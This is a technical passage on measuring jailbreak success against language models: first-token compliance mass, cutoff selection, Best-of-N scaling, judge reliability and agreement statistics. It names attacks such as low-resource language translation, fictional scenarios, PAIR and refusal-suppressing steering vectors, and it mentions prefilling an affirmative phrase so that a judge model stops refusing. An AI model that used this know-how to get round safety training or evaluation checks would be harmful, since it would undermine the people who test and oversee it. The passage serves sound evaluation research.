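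Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead predict how the attack success rate for a whole test set grows with the number of attempts. They assume that success probabilities vary across prompts according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A small $\alpha$ means that many prompts have probabilities near zero, so the success rate rises slowly. Given the rate after $n$ attempts per prompt, their preferred estimate of the rate after $N$ attempts is

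$$\mathrm{ASR@}N \approx 1 - (1 - \mathrm{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

For example, if 60% of prompts succeed within 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.4, the formula predicts that 84% will succeed within 1,000. In their experiments, predictions for 1,000 attempts based on 100 had an average error of 1.66 percentage points according to the abstract and 1.25 according to the introduction. A simpler method had an average error of 12.04 points. They also found that one attack could overtake another as the number of attempts grew.

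A single forward pass can detect a compliance mass as small as one in a million, but even an exact compliance mass can be badly misleading when failures are rare. Suppose compliant openings have a total probability of 0.0001, but one in 1,000 replies that open with a refusal goes on to comply. The overall probability of compliance is then at least about 0.001, ten times the compliance mass.

### The costs of the two errors

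A researcher who treats the cutoff as a decision rule can derive it from how bad each kind of error is. Let $q$ be the probability that an attack succeeded by the researcher's chosen standard. Let $c_F$ be the loss from counting a failed attack as a success and $c_M$ the loss from missing a successful one, and assume that correct verdicts carry no loss.

Calling the attack a success is wrong with probability $1-q$, so its expected cost is $(1-q)c_F$. Calling it a failure is wrong with probability $q$, so its expected cost is $q\,c_M$. Calling it a success is at least as good when

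$$(1-q)\,c_F \le q\,c_M, \quad \text{or} \quad q \ge \frac{c_F}{c_F + c_M}$$

The right cutoff depends only on how bad a false positive is relative to a false negative, and it is 0.5 only when the two are equally bad. This is a special case of a result in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001). Elkan gives the example of a large credit card transaction, which a bank may reasonably decline even if it is most likely legitimate.

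In some jailbreak evaluations, it is hard to defend treating false positives and missed attacks as equally bad. A company testing a model before release might consider a missed attack nine times as bad as a false positive, which gives a cutoff of 0.1. A researcher who wants to claim that a new attack works might consider a false positive four times as bad as a missed attack, which gives a cutoff of 0.8.

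The derivation also requires $q$ to be calibrated, so attacks should succeed on about 70% of prompts with a $q$ of 0.7. The compliance mass is calibrated for the first token under the sampling settings used to compute it, but not necessarily for whole replies. If only one in five prompts with a compliance mass near 0.5 led to a reply that carried out the request, $q$ for those prompts would be 0.2, and a researcher who considers false positives and false negatives equally bad should count them as failures.

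Other scores between 0 and 1 have the same problem. Nguyen and colleagues apply a 0.5 cutoff to two of their judges: a classifier that gives each reply a risk score, and the prompted model, which rates specificity and convincingness from 1 to 5 and scores refusals as zero. In the published version of the prompted model's scoring method, a reply rated 3 on both scales gets exactly 0.5. That score is the midpoint of a quality scale and has no particular connection to a 50% chance of success.

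### Fitting the cutoff to labelled replies

A score can be badly calibrated and still put cases in the right order. Elkan notes that naive Bayes classifiers usually give probabilities too close to 0 or 1 but tend to rank cases correctly, and recommends finding the best cutoff for them empirically. The same approach could work for the compliance mass if prompts with higher masses generally lead to more compliant replies.

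To choose a cutoff from data, a researcher would generate completions for a sample of prompts, label them, and compute the compliance mass for each prompt. The best cutoff minimizes the total of false and missed successes, weighted by how serious each kind of error is. Suppose that in a sample of ten prompts, the model complied on the four with masses of 0.97, 0.91, 0.84 and 0.41, and did not comply on the six with masses of 0.72, 0.63, 0.55, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02.

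| Cutoff | False successes | Missed successes | Total cost with equal costs | Total cost if a missed success costs five times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

If both kinds of error count equally, 0.8 is the best of these cutoffs, and if missed successes count five times as much, 0.4 is the best. A cutoff of 0.5 is the worst in both cases.

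Ten prompts are far too few to settle on a cutoff, since any value above 0.72 and up to 0.84 would give the same verdicts as 0.8. A cutoff chosen for its performance on one sample will also tend to perform better on that sample than on new prompts. The researcher should therefore test it on a separate set of prompts that played no part in the choice, and keep all rewordings of a request in the same set. The completions should also be generated with the decoding settings under study, because a cutoff fitted to greedy replies may not suit sampled ones.

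Even a well-tested cutoff may not carry over to a new attack or model. Elkan shows how to correct a calibrated probability when the share of successes changes from $b$ to $b'$. In terms of odds, the correction is

$$\frac{q'}{1-q'} = \frac{q}{1-q} \times \frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}$$

If half of the attacks in the original sample succeeded but only 10% do in the new one, a prompt that originally had a 0.5 probability of success now has a probability of 0.1. A researcher who considers false positives and false negatives equally bad would then need a cutoff of 0.9 on the original probability. This correction assumes that the distribution of scores among successful attacks hasn't changed, nor has the distribution among failed ones. An attack that changes the opening of a reply without changing the rest would break that assumption, and the researcher would need new labels.

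### A trained refusal token

*Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-3 8B to start every reply with one of two special tokens, one for refusing and one for responding. At run time, the software inserts the refusal token whenever its probability exceeds a threshold chosen by the user. This threshold changes the model's behavior, whereas the cutoff in the first-token criterion only changes how a researcher classifies that behavior.

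The best threshold depended on the setup. Jain and colleagues tried values in steps of 0.1 and compared F1 scores, which combine the share of refusals that were appropriate with the share of questions the model should have refused that it did refuse. The best threshold was 0.1 for a model trained to refuse questions that depend on the current date or on recent events. For another model, which had five refusal tokens for different kinds of request, the best threshold on their total probability was 0.6. If the refusal and response tokens together have nearly all the probability, these thresholds correspond to compliance cutoffs of about 0.9 and 0.4. They chose the thresholds on the same questions they used to report the scores, so the improvements may be somewhat smaller on new questions.

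On a broader set of requests, lowering the threshold for a single refusal token to 0.1 also raised the refusal rate from 13.3% to 22.8% on requests the model should have answered.

The special tokens did not always match the replies that followed, even though Jain and colleagues had trained the model to match them. A judge labelled 29 of the 1,048 replies that began with the refusal token as answers, and 46 of the 323 that began with the response token as refusals. Many of those 29 replies opened by disclaiming personal opinions and then answered the question.

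The probabilities were also imperfectly calibrated. Jain and colleagues found an average gap between predicted and actual rates of 0.12 for the token itself and 0.27 for refusal in the full reply. Using a softmax temperature of 2 reduced these gaps to 0.11 and 0.23. Ordinary opening words such as "Sure" have not been trained the way this token was, so there is even less reason to assume that their probabilities are calibrated for whole replies.

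### Thresholds for longer sequences

A 0.5 cutoff is much less suitable for whole replies than for long refusal phrases, because their probabilities are even lower. A reply of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability of only about 0.00003. A fixed cutoff would reject nearly every long reply, including those the model typically gives.

Lin and colleagues ran into this problem when they defined what they call a jailbreak oracle, a procedure that determines whether a model can give a harmful reply with at least a certain likelihood. They point out that a fixed threshold would either limit the search to unrealistically short replies or be too permissive to mean much. Their threshold instead depends on the length $n$:

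$$\tau(n) = \varepsilon \cdot L_n$$

Here $L_n$ is the average probability of the first $n$ tokens of a sampled reply, estimated from replies to harmless prompts, and $\varepsilon$ is a number the user chooses. With $\varepsilon = 1$, a harmful reply has to be at least as probable as this average. Smaller values allow less probable replies.

On Llama 3.1 8B, Lin and colleagues found harmful replies for more prompts as they lowered $\varepsilon$: 12.5% with $\varepsilon = 1$, 24.22% with $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$ and 31.25% with $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$. These percentages are lower bounds because each search had a ten-minute limit. At $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$, the search ran out of time on 69.53% of prompts.

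Lin and colleagues say $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$ corresponds to jailbreaks that may appear once in 10,000 replies, but this doesn't follow from the definition. If $L_n$ is 0.00003, the threshold is 0.000000003, which is the probability of one exact reply. The total probability of all harmful replies could be much higher, since a model can express the same content in a huge number of ways.

The total probability of many replies also doesn't have to shrink as the replies get longer. The probabilities of all the replies that begin with "Sure" add up to the probability of "Sure" as the first token. The total probability of replies that open with a compliant token therefore equals the compliance mass, however long the replies are. A cutoff of 0.5 on that total means "more likely than not" at any length.

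## What do judges of full completions measure, and how reliable are they?

Fitting a cutoff to data requires completions labeled by a judge. Researchers usually treat these labels as correct when they test a measure that takes less compute, so the judge's mistakes distort the test.

### How a completion becomes a label

A keyword rule searches the completion for refusal phrases and counts a success if it finds none. This measures whether the reply is free of refusals, or only whether its opening is, if the rule checks just the first few words. Ran, Liu and colleagues (2024) reviewed about 90 jailbreak papers in *JailbreakEval* and found that each study had its own list of phrases. Some lists include "illegal" and "unethical", so a reply that carries out the request but adds a legal warning counts as a refusal. One list even includes "Sure, here is a". When Ran and colleagues tested 22 judges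 on 50 replies with human labels, the rule named after the study with that list missed all 31 successes, probably because many of them opened with those words.

The most familiar trained classifier comes from HarmBench, a public benchmark for comparing attacks and defences. It is Llama-2 13B, fine-tuned on labelled examples to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the reply fulfils the harmful request, which is the third of the four outcomes. If "yes" and "no" share nearly all the probability, greedy decoding picks whichever is above 0.5, so the judge's verdict is itself a first-token test with a cutoff of 0.5.

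Some classifiers measure something other than the four outcomes. OpenAI's moderation service checks text for categories such as hate and violence, regardless of whether the text answers a request. In Ran and colleagues' test, every reply it flagged was a success, but it flagged only 29% of the successes.

A rubric judge is a general-purpose model with written scoring instructions. The best-known rubric is StrongREJECT, from Souly and colleagues' study of empty jailbreaks. The judge decides whether the reply refuses ($r = 1$ if so, otherwise 0) and rates how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) it is, each from 1 to 5. Nguyen and colleagues give the combined score as

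$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s + c - 2}{8}$$

A reply that doesn't refuse and gets ratings of 4 and 5 scores 0.875. This rubric comes closest to measuring the fourth outcome, useful harmful content, but a specific and convincing answer can still be wrong.

Graded scores need a cutoff too. Because $z$ moves in steps of 0.125, it matters whether 0.5 itself counts as a success. Nguyen and colleagues counted only scores above 0.5. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, applied the same rubric but counted 0.5 as a success. Exactly 12.6% of their harmful items had that score, and all of them would have been failures under Nguyen and colleagues' rule. According to *TRAP* (2026), the judges released with two well-known attacks, PAIR and TAP, count only the highest rating as a success.

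Human raters can measure any of the four outcomes, depending on their instructions. For *ATTCK-R* (2026), two doctoral students in cybersecurity rated conversations as no violation, a violation or a severe violation of policy, and the study merged the last two into one positive class. In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) required a reply to be complete, on-topic, detailed and realistic. They add that no model gave them materially harmful information that wasn't already on the internet. Even these human labels therefore measure whether a model carried out a request, and give little indication of how much its reply would help someone do harm.

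### The same attacks under different judges

Nguyen and colleagues compared eight attacks on three models, using a keyword rule, a trained classifier and a rubric judge. The classifier was trained on pairs of replies in which people had preferred one for its helpfulness and harmlessness. The rubric judge was Qwen3-30B with the StrongREJECT instructions. Each percentage below is out of 150 cases, except the averages.

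| Attack | Keyword rule | Trained classifier | Rubric judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong ranks first of the eight attacks under the keyword rule and the classifier, and last under the rubric judge. But the rubric judge is more lenient than the classifier on the fictional scenario, where it counted 56 successes and the classifier counted none. No correction factor could therefore convert one judge's counts into another's.

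Some of the difference comes from how the study chose which reply to judge. Several attacks, including the translation one, produced more than one reply per request. The keyword rule counted a success if any of those replies lacked a refusal phrase. The classifier was given only the reply that a separate scorer had picked, and the rubric judge used the highest score it gave to any reply. This can't explain the difference for the fictional scenario, which produced a single reply.

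In Nguyen and colleagues' test of 100 replies to each unchanged request, the keyword rule gave 100%, the classifier 80% and the rubric judge 50%. An informal reading by hand gave about 42%, closest to the rubric judge's figure. This offers some support for the rubric judge, but the reader had no written criteria, and nobody has validated this version of the judge against independent labels.

A smaller study, Akar's (2026) bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, compares keywords with the HarmBench classifier directly. It uses 22 harmful prompts, one from each category of a dataset. In one experiment, Akar steered Gemma-2-2B away from refusing by adding a vector, at four strengths, to its internal activations.

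| Steering strength | HarmBench classifier | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22.7% | 63.6% |
| 1.0 | 50.0% | 81.8% |
| 1.5 | 50.0% | 90.9% |
| 2.0 | 40.9% | 77.3% |

Akar describes the phrase-based rate as roughly twice the HarmBench rate. The ratio ranges from 1.6 to 2.8 here and reaches 3.3 in another experiment in the thesis. With only 22 prompts, one reply changes a rate by 4.5 points, so the exact ratios are unreliable, but the phrase-based rate is higher every time. Akar also rejudged the outputs of an earlier study and got much lower success rates than those originally reported, which Akar attributes to the choice of judge.

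### Checking judges against human labels

Disagreement between two judges doesn't show which one is wrong. Zhu and colleagues hand-labelled 800 replies from four models under attack and compared three judges with those labels: the HarmBench classifier, Llama-3 70B with instructions from the JailbreakBench benchmark, and a small Gemma model trained to give StrongREJECT scores. The first two overstated attack success rates by up to 30 percentage points. On Gemma-2, a true rate of about 10% was measured as nearly 40%.

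None of the judges labelled a direct refusal as a success. The errors came from replies that were incomplete or missed the point of the request. One reply introduced a tutorial with "Sure, here is" and then stopped. HarmBench and JailbreakBench labelled it unsafe, while StrongREJECT gave it only 0.13. Another reply treated a request about planting a bomb as a gardening question and advised regular watering. All three judges labelled it unsafe, StrongREJECT with a score of 0.93. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the judges' developers had worked mostly with older models, whose replies were usually either plain refusals or harmful answers.

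StrongREJECT did best of the three, but the comparison favored it because Zhu and colleagues chose its cutoff of 0.6 to maximize its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) on the same 800 replies.

Huang and colleagues found a different pattern of errors. They collected replies from GPT-4o mini under 11 attacks, excluded any with phrases such as "I'm sorry", and labelled 330 others. They counted a reply as a success only if it completely answered the request. Precision is the share of a judge's reported successes that were real, and recall is the share of real successes that the judge identified.

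| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 80.3% | 53.5% | 84.9% |
| HarmBench instructions, GPT-4o mini | 79.7% | 52.7% | 80.8% |
| StrongREJECT instructions, GPT-4o mini | 80.9% | 69.2% | 25.7% |
| JailbreakRadar instructions, GPT-4o mini | 29.1% | 23.6% | 98.6% |
| Keyword filter, then Llama Guard | 77.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The accuracy column is misleading because only 73 of the 330 replies were successes, so a judge that always answered "no" would be right 77.9% of the time (last row). The HarmBench classifier's precision and recall imply that it reported 116 successes, a rate of 35% when the true rate was 22%. StrongREJECT undercounted, missing about three quarters of the successes. The judge in JailbreakRadar, another benchmark, tends to accept any affirmative reply regardless of its content, a mistake that a first-token test could also make.

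Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, was the most accurate of 22 judges in Ran and colleagues' test, at 90%. That test used replies from one model to one attack. In Huang and colleagues' test, a judge that applied a keyword filter before Llama Guard found no successes. The two studies may also have used different versions of Llama Guard, but a judge's accuracy on one set of replies is a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

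### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement between two judges can be high merely because successes are rare. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of replies on which the judges agree, and $P_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each labels a reply a success. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means agreement below chance.

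Luo and colleagues had two judges label the same 100 replies from Llama-3.1 8B. Llama Guard 3 labeled 27 as successes. Qwen3-14B, instructed to accept only substantive and actionable help, labeled 14, all among those 27. The judges therefore agreed on 87 replies. By chance, both would label a reply a success with probability 0.27 × 0.14 and a failure with probability 0.73 × 0.86, for an expected agreement of 0.666. Cohen's κ is therefore (0.87 − 0.666)/(1 − 0.666), or 0.61. Even with this level of agreement, the success rate from Llama Guard 3 was almost twice the rate from Qwen3-14B.

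On replies from a Qwen model, the same two judges agreed 94% of the time, but κ was only 0.55 because successes were rarer and chance agreement was higher. In *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026), GPT-4 matched the majority of three human raters at a similar rate, on 96% of 100 replies, but κ was 0.92. Chance agreement was only about 50% because 49 of the replies were harmful and 51 were not.

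Fleiss' κ extends the idea to three or more judges. $P_o$ becomes the average share of pairs of judges that agree on a reply, and $P_e$ is calculated from how often each label occurs overall (*SoK*, 2026). Luo and colleagues report a Fleiss' κ of about 0.3 for three judges, with values from 0.21 to 0.30 for different groups of replies. If the judges called 30% of replies successes overall, a κ of 0.3 would mean that pairs of judges agreed on about 71% of replies on average, compared with 58% by chance.

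That figure probably exaggerates how much competent judges disagree. Luo and colleagues' third judge was Gemma-2 9B with the StrongREJECT instructions, which they used because they couldn't obtain the official version. It failed to recognize about 30% of plain refusals. For instance, it gave a score of 0.875 to a reply that declined to write a sexist email. They left this judge out of their statistical conclusions.

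The other two judges still gave very different results on stronger attacks. For an attack that tries many variants of a prompt, the success rate was 94% by Llama Guard's labels and 26% by Qwen3's. For PAIR, the rates were 52% and 7%. Llama Guard had also guided several of the attack searches, and a search that keeps whatever a judge accepts will tend to find that judge's mistakes.

People also disagree with each other, which limits how closely we can expect a judge to agree with them. Three raters of 100 replies from Huang and colleagues' dataset reached a κ of 0.86, and the two students in *ATTCK-R* reached 0.73. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) provides a useful comparison, although its labelling task is different. Its judge agreed with human raters at a κ of 0.71, and the raters agreed with each other at 0.76. A judge that close to the human figure agrees with people about as well as they agree with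 each other, though it could still share their mistakes.

### The judge model, the length of the reply and the cost

Changing the model behind a judge can change its verdicts even when the instructions stay the same. StrongREJECT is the clearest example. Of the three versions Zhu and colleagues compared, the one using GPT-4o mini missed most successes, the one using Gemma-2 9B counted many refusals as successes, and the one using a specially trained Gemma model was the most accurate. Studies that report StrongREJECT scores therefore need to name the model.

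In *ATTCK-R*, three judge models got F1 scores of 86%, 66% and 62% on the same 279 labelled conversations. In *MultiBreak* (2026), the success rates given by two recent judges differed by about 30% for each of two models. Some judges fail to give a score at all. Akar tried GPT and Claude models as judges, but their safety classifiers interfered with scoring. Zhu and colleagues started their judge's answer with an affirmative phrase to keep it from refusing to evaluate sensitive replies.

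The length limit on completions affects labels too. Luo and colleagues stopped most replies at 256 tokens, while Arditi and colleagues allowed 512. Suppose a model starts a bread recipe, reaches the ingredients by token 256, and would refuse to continue at token 300. A keyword rule would label the shorter version a success and the longer one a failure. If the model would instead have finished the recipe, a judge that requires a complete recipe could label the shorter version a failure and the longer one a success. Success rates are therefore hard to compare unless the limits match.

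An answer's length can also affect a judge's rating. In a side experiment, Nguyen and colleagues had three models rate the general quality of answers from 1 to 10, before and after adding padding that contained no new information. Padding raised the average rating from Llama 2 by 0.18 and from Vicuna by 0.21, but lowered the average from Qwen3 by 0.28. These effects are small and come from a different task, but they show that the direction of a length bias can depend on the judge.

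Human labels are the most expensive. Ran and colleagues cite one study that paid its raters $27.50 an hour. At an assumed two minutes per reply, labeling 800 replies would take about 27 hours and cost about $730 per rater. Keyword rules cost almost nothing. Model judges fall in between, and their cost grows with the length of the replies because they read every token. Huang and colleagues' judge breaks a reply into pieces and refines the evidence over several rounds, and it was 97.3% accurate on their 330 replies. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to reproduce its verdicts in a single response, with 95.2% accuracy.

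### A judge as the standard for a first-token measure

If a judge's error rates are known, their effect on a success rate is easy to calculate. Let $p$ be the true success rate, $\alpha$ the share of failures that the judge labels as successes, and $\beta$ the share of successes that it labels as failures. The rate it reports is

$$\hat{p} = (1-\beta)\,p + \alpha\,(1-p)$$

*ATTCK-R* estimates $\alpha$ at about 0.12 and $\beta$ at about 0.15 for its judge, and gives the resulting error in the success rate as about ±2.5 percentage points. With these values, that holds only for true rates between about 35% and 54%, where the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. A true rate of 5% would come out as 16%, and a true rate of 90% as 78%. Solving the equation for $p$ gives a corrected rate:

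$$p = \frac{\hat{p} - \alpha}{1 - \alpha - \beta}$$

The correction works only if the judge makes errors equally often on the replies in question. That may not hold, because Zhu and colleagues' judges did worst on incomplete and off-target replies, which some models give far more often than others.

The same errors limit how well a first-token measure can appear to perform. Suppose 30% of attacks truly succeed and a first-token measure classifies every attack correctly. It would still agree with a judge that has the *ATTCK-R* error rates on only 87% of replies, with a κ of 0.70, and a researcher might wrongly attribute the disagreement to the first-token measure.

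Mistakes that a first-token measure shares with a judge have the opposite effect and raise the agreement between them. The reply that announced a tutorial and then stopped opens with "Sure". The HarmBench classifier counted it as a success, a keyword rule would too, and so would the first-token criterion if "Sure" was a probable opening. If many replies are like this one, a first-token measure will agree closely with both judges and still be wrong about whether the model carried out the request. Agreement with a keyword rule is especially weak evidence, because that rule also tests for refusal and doesn't check whether the reply contains an answer.

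Whether a judge is a good enough standard therefore depends on the outcome being measured. A keyword rule is adequate for identifying replies that don't refuse, once someone has read enough replies to check its list. A classifier or rubric judge can label most of the data on whether replies carry out the request, if people also label a random sample from each attack and model, without seeing either verdict, to estimate the judge's errors. None of these judges is a sufficient standard for useful harmful content, because the people whose labels were used to check them didn't have to establish that the content would work.

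## How well does the first token predict the rest of the reply?

With labelled completions, a researcher can check whether the prompts with a high compliance mass are really the ones where the attack worked. The checks described here test relatives of the compliance mass, such as the logit gap, rather than the mass itself. Their results vary a lot between models and attacks. (Models that write out their reasoning before they answer raise a separate problem.)

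### Why the opening is informative

The first token helps predict the rest of the reply largely because of how companies train models to refuse. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared two safety-trained chat models, from the Llama-2 and Gemma families, with their base models. They paired 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the chat and base models' next-token distributions at each position in the answer. The divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later on. They call this shallow safety alignment, meaning that training mainly changes how a reply begins.

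A refusing opening is often enough to keep the rest of the reply harmless, even in a model without safety training. The Llama-2 base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions, but only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues made it start with "I apologize, but I cannot". Text that begins by refusing rarely goes on to help, and a base model learns this from ordinary writing. To some extent, a harmful opening also leads to a harmful reply. As more of the first tokens of a harmful answer were supplied, the chat models' rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50%.

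Qi and colleagues think ordinary training methods make it hard to teach a model to refuse after it has begun to comply. People who write example refusals usually refuse from the start. In reinforcement learning, the model gets feedback on its own replies, and once nearly all of those open with a refusal, training has little chance to correct what follows a compliant opening.

These results support testing the first few words more than testing the first token alone. With the shorter opening "I apologize", the Llama-2 base model still gave harmful replies 14.4% of the time, about seven times the rate with the longer phrase. A single "I" presumably restricts the reply even less.

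More recent work supports the idea that safety training creates the first-token signal. In *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, Li, Wu and Liu (2026) measured the logit gap between the top refusal token and the top affirmative token on 50 harmful prompts for three newer model families. The gap was 1.6 to 2.6 for the base models and 9.0 to 15.7 for the chat models. But the base models' gaps were positive on 41 to 49 of the 50 prompts, so a cutoff of zero would classify those responses as refusals. Since Qi and colleagues' base models complied with most harmful instructions, a small positive gap in a base model probably reflects how common "I" is as an opening word rather than a tendency to refuse.

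### How researchers score the prediction

Validation studies usually report the ROC-AUC, also written AUROC or just AUC. The ROC curve shows, for every possible cutoff, the share of real positives that a score catches against the share of negatives that it wrongly flags. The area under this curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half:

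$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Pr(s_+ > s_-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s_+ = s_-)$$

Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ordering gives 1. In the invented sample of ten prompts used earlier to fit a cutoff, the model complied on prompts with masses of 0.97, 0.91, 0.84 and 0.41 and did not comply on those with 0.72, 0.63, 0.55, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02. The success has the higher mass in 21 of the 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of a success and a failure, so the AUC is 0.875. Yet a cutoff of 0.5 misclassifies four of the ten prompts. The AUC measures only the ordering, so a high value is no evidence that 0.5 is a good cutoff.

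### What the validation studies found

Li and colleagues tested how well the logit gap predicted whether the model refused, using 100 harmful prompts on each of four models. The AUC over all 400 cases was 0.84. The models refused none of the prompts with a negative gap and 94% of those with a gap above 20.

The AUC for individual models ranged from 0.66 to 0.98, so the pooled figure could badly mislead someone studying a single model. At 0.98, the gap is nearly as good as reading the reply. At 0.66, it ranks a refused prompt above an answered one only about two times in three. Pooling also compares prompts across models, so differences between the models affect the pooled AUC.

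Li and colleagues cite Li and Liu's earlier paper on the logit gap as independent validation, but the two papers share two authors, so neither is a test by outsiders.

*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* tested how well a three-token opening predicts whether the full reply is a refusal. Its score is the log-probability that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct starts its reply with "I can't". The paper compared this score with labels of full replies, half of them to harmful prompts. A language model and human reviewers agreed almost perfectly on the labels for a sample of 100 replies (κ = 0.93). On a balanced sample, the score had an AUROC of 0.764.

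The same study shows that a score can order replies well even when a cutoff of 0.5 is useless. It fitted a simple model to predict the log-probability of "I can't", and the threshold that best separated refusals from other replies was about −28, a probability of less than one in a trillion. The study attributes this to log-probabilities being low even for prompts the model refuses. A cutoff of 0.5 on the probability of "I can't" would therefore count almost every refusal as a successful bypass.

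This result is also strange. Most of the model's refusals opened with "I can't", so it should have given the phrase a substantial probability on many of the prompts it refused. An error in the chat template, such as a missing line break before the reply, would produce this pattern, but this is only a guess. A researcher who looked only at the AUROC would not have noticed the pattern.

To defend their first-token proxy, Kumar and Ahuja collected pairs in which a model refused a harmful prompt but answered a jailbroken version of it, according to the HarmBench classifier. They then counted how often both replies began with the same word, and found 102 of 1,018 pairs (10.0%) for a Llama model and 82 of 1,504 (5.5%) for Gemma-2. Most of the matching pairs came from a few types of jailbreak, so the researchers argue that the proxy's failures are largely predictable.

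Those percentages cover only one kind of mistake, in which a successful reply opens like a refusal. A low rate of shared first words is good evidence that this mistake is rare. But every jailbroken reply in the sample was a success, so the percentages can't show how often a reply opens unlike a refusal and then fails to answer.

Kumar and Ahuja also checked whole replies for 50 jailbreaks on the Llama model, comparing three methods of restoring a refusal. Their own method did best by both its first-token scores and the HarmBench classifier's labels. When the differences between methods are large, a proxy can identify the best of three even if it is often wrong about individual prompts.

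### Compliant openings that lead nowhere

Li and colleagues give the clearest count of false successes. Their search altered refused prompts until the logit gap turned negative, and a language model then judged the 167 replies.

| Model | Replies | Harmful | Partly harmful | Not harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 46 | 12 | 18 | 16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39 | 10 | 12 | 17 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 41 | 5 | 11 | 25 |
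| Qwen-3-4B | 41 | 3 | 9 | 29 |
| All | 167 | 30 | 50 | 87 |

All 167 attacks would have counted as successful under the first-token test, but only 48% of the replies were harmful, even counting partly harmful ones. Under a stricter standard, 18% were. By the broader standard, the rate ranges from 29% for Qwen to 65% for Mistral. The researchers had no human labels to check the judge against, so these rates are subject to the usual judge error.

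In a false success, the model may agree and then refuse, agree and provide nothing, or answer a harmless version of the question, as in the gardening reply.

Agreeing and then refusing seems to be common. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, tracked the balance between compliance and refusal tokens through 720 replies from four models under three attacks. In 40.0% of failed attacks, the balance favoured compliance before the first token but favoured refusal on average over the whole reply. This reversal occurred in 7.7% of successful attacks.

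These figures limit how accurate a first-token test could have been on this data. About 285 of the attacks succeeded (39.6%) and about 435 failed. A test that checked only whether the balance favoured compliance at the start would have counted at least 174 of the failures as successes. Even if it had caught every real success, at most 62% of the successes it reported would have been real.

The finding also suggests that safety training can affect more than the first few tokens. Current models evidently can still refuse after a start that favours compliance, and they do so often enough to affect measurements.

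### Refusing openings that lead to an answer

Missed successes are rarer in most of the available data. In one of Kumar and Ahuja's examples, the reply opened with "I cannot fulfill your request" and then gave a second answer that complied. In another, the reply was in numbered parts, so its first token was the Roman numeral "I", which a token list can't distinguish from the "I" in "I can't".

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted such cases on a larger scale in *Depth, Not Breadth*. They generated 10,000 replies from each of four models, using one attack against a defence that asks the model to assess the request before answering it. They searched the first 400 characters of each reply, which is much more than one token, for a refusal phrase, and a separate judge labelled whether the reply carried out the request.

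Of the replies that opened with a refusal, at most 0.57% were successes. But for Qwen2.5-7B, 31% of all successful replies opened with a refusal, typically "I cannot assist with this request", and then completed the task anyway. This share is large because 96.3% of Qwen's replies opened with a refusal and only a small number of its replies were successes.

This matters most when attacks rarely succeed. Judging replies by their openings would have missed nearly a third of the successful attacks on Qwen under this defence, even though nearly all the replies that opened with a refusal were failed attacks. For the other three models, it would have missed between 0% and 4% of successful attacks.

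### From compliance mass to real success

Both kinds of error fit into one formula. Let $a$ be the probability that the attack really succeeds when the first token comes from the compliant set, and let $b$ be the probability when it doesn't. The overall probability of success is

$$q = P_C\,a + (1-P_C)\,b$$

This is exact if $P_C$, $a$ and $b$ refer to the same prompt and sampling settings. False successes lower $a$, and missed successes raise $b$. If every compliant opening led to a real success and no other opening did, $a$ would be 1, $b$ would be 0, and the compliance mass $P_C$ would equal the probability of success.

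With invented values of $a = 0.48$ and $b = 0.02$, a prompt with a compliance mass of 0.5 has

$$q = 0.5 \times 0.48 + 0.5 \times 0.02 = 0.25$$

With a cutoff of 0.5, this attack counts as a success under the first-token criterion, although it fails three times in four. Raising the cutoff can't fully solve the problem, because $q$ is only 0.48 even when a compliant opening is certain.

When $a$ is larger than $b$, the compliance mass that gives a desired probability of success $q^*$ is

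$$P_C = \frac{q^* - b}{a - b}$$

A result above 1 means that no compliance mass is high enough. Some further invented values show how much the answer can vary.

| $a$ | $b$ | $q$ when $P_C = 0.5$ | Compliance mass needed for $q = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.25 | None |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A cutoff of 0.5 on the compliance mass means "more likely than not to succeed" only when $a + b = 1$. The last row meets this condition even though 30% of compliant openings fail there and 30% of other openings succeed, because the two errors cancel out at 0.5.

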